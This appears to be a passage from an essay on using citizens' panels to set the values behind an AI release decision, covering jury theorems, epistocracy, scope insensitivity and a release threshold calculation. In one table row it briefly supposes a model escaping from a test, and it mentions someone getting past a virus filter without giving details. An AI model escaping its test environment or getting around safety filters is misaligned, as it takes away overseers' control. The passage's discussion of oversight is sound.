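The best-known reply about competence is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If 101 people each have a 55% chance of being right and decide independently, their majority is right 84% of the time, slightly more often than an expert who is right 80% of the time. But if each has a 45% chance, the majority is right 16% of the time. Ordinary people may well fall below 50% on technical questions where the obvious answer is wrong, and a shared briefing makes their mistakes less independent. Landemore puts more weight on diversity, since people with different experience notice different problems. Diversity probably helps more with finding out who a model could hurt than with estimating how often its filter fails.

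David Estlund, the philosopher who coined "epistocracy", argues instead that knowing better doesn't give anyone the right to rule. People can reasonably disagree about who counts as an expert, and any test of knowledge may favour some groups' interests over others'. Many of the people who know most about AI also own shares in the companies developing it. In 2023, Sam Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an expert regulator. Landemore, Sorota and Tang responded in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* by arguing for citizens chosen by lot.

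The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Brennan discusses a scheme of Claudio López-Guerra's that is very nearly a citizens' panel, in which a lottery picks a small electorate whose members must study the issues before they can vote. An epistocrat also has little reason to object to a panel that only decides how bad a catastrophe would be, because no expert has a better claim to judge that.

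### Questions from a release decision

A panel is most useful for the parts of the decision that depend on values, and least useful for the facts.

| Question | Suitable for a panel? |
|---|---|
| How much should the committee count a serious failure as costing? | Yes, though the organisers need to ask in more than one way |
| If test answers are ambiguous, is it worse to treat safe ones as dangerous or dangerous ones as safe? | Yes, once experts have explained what follows from each mistake |
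| Who should bear the risk of an early trial, and what should they get in return? | Yes |
| What must the company do if a model escapes from a test? | Yes for rules made in advance, no during the emergency |
| How much would three more months reduce the risk? | No |
| Does the virus filter work? | No |
| Should this model go out next week? | No, since the answer depends on the two questions above it and a panel would take too long |

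Xiyue gives another reason to keep technical diagnosis away from panels: the necessary details may be dangerous. Telling 100 members of the public exactly how someone got past the virus filter could help others do the same.

Even the value questions need care. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People who hardly react to a hundredfold difference in the number of birds won't easily choose between losses of $1,000 billion and $10,000 billion. The organisers could show each member failures of several sizes side by side, point out inconsistent answers, and let the member revise them.

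Like an audit, a panel should start while the company is still training the model. If it started only when the chief executive asked to release the model, and took four months as the Cambridge board did, the delay would cost about $1.3 billion. The committee could reuse the panel's result for later models until something important changed.

If the panel's median answer is that a serious failure would cost $10 trillion, the committee's threshold falls to 0.01 percentage points. The chief executive's estimate of the avoidable risk (0.02 points) and the head of safety's (0.3 points) both exceed that threshold, so the committee should delay the release whichever of them is right.
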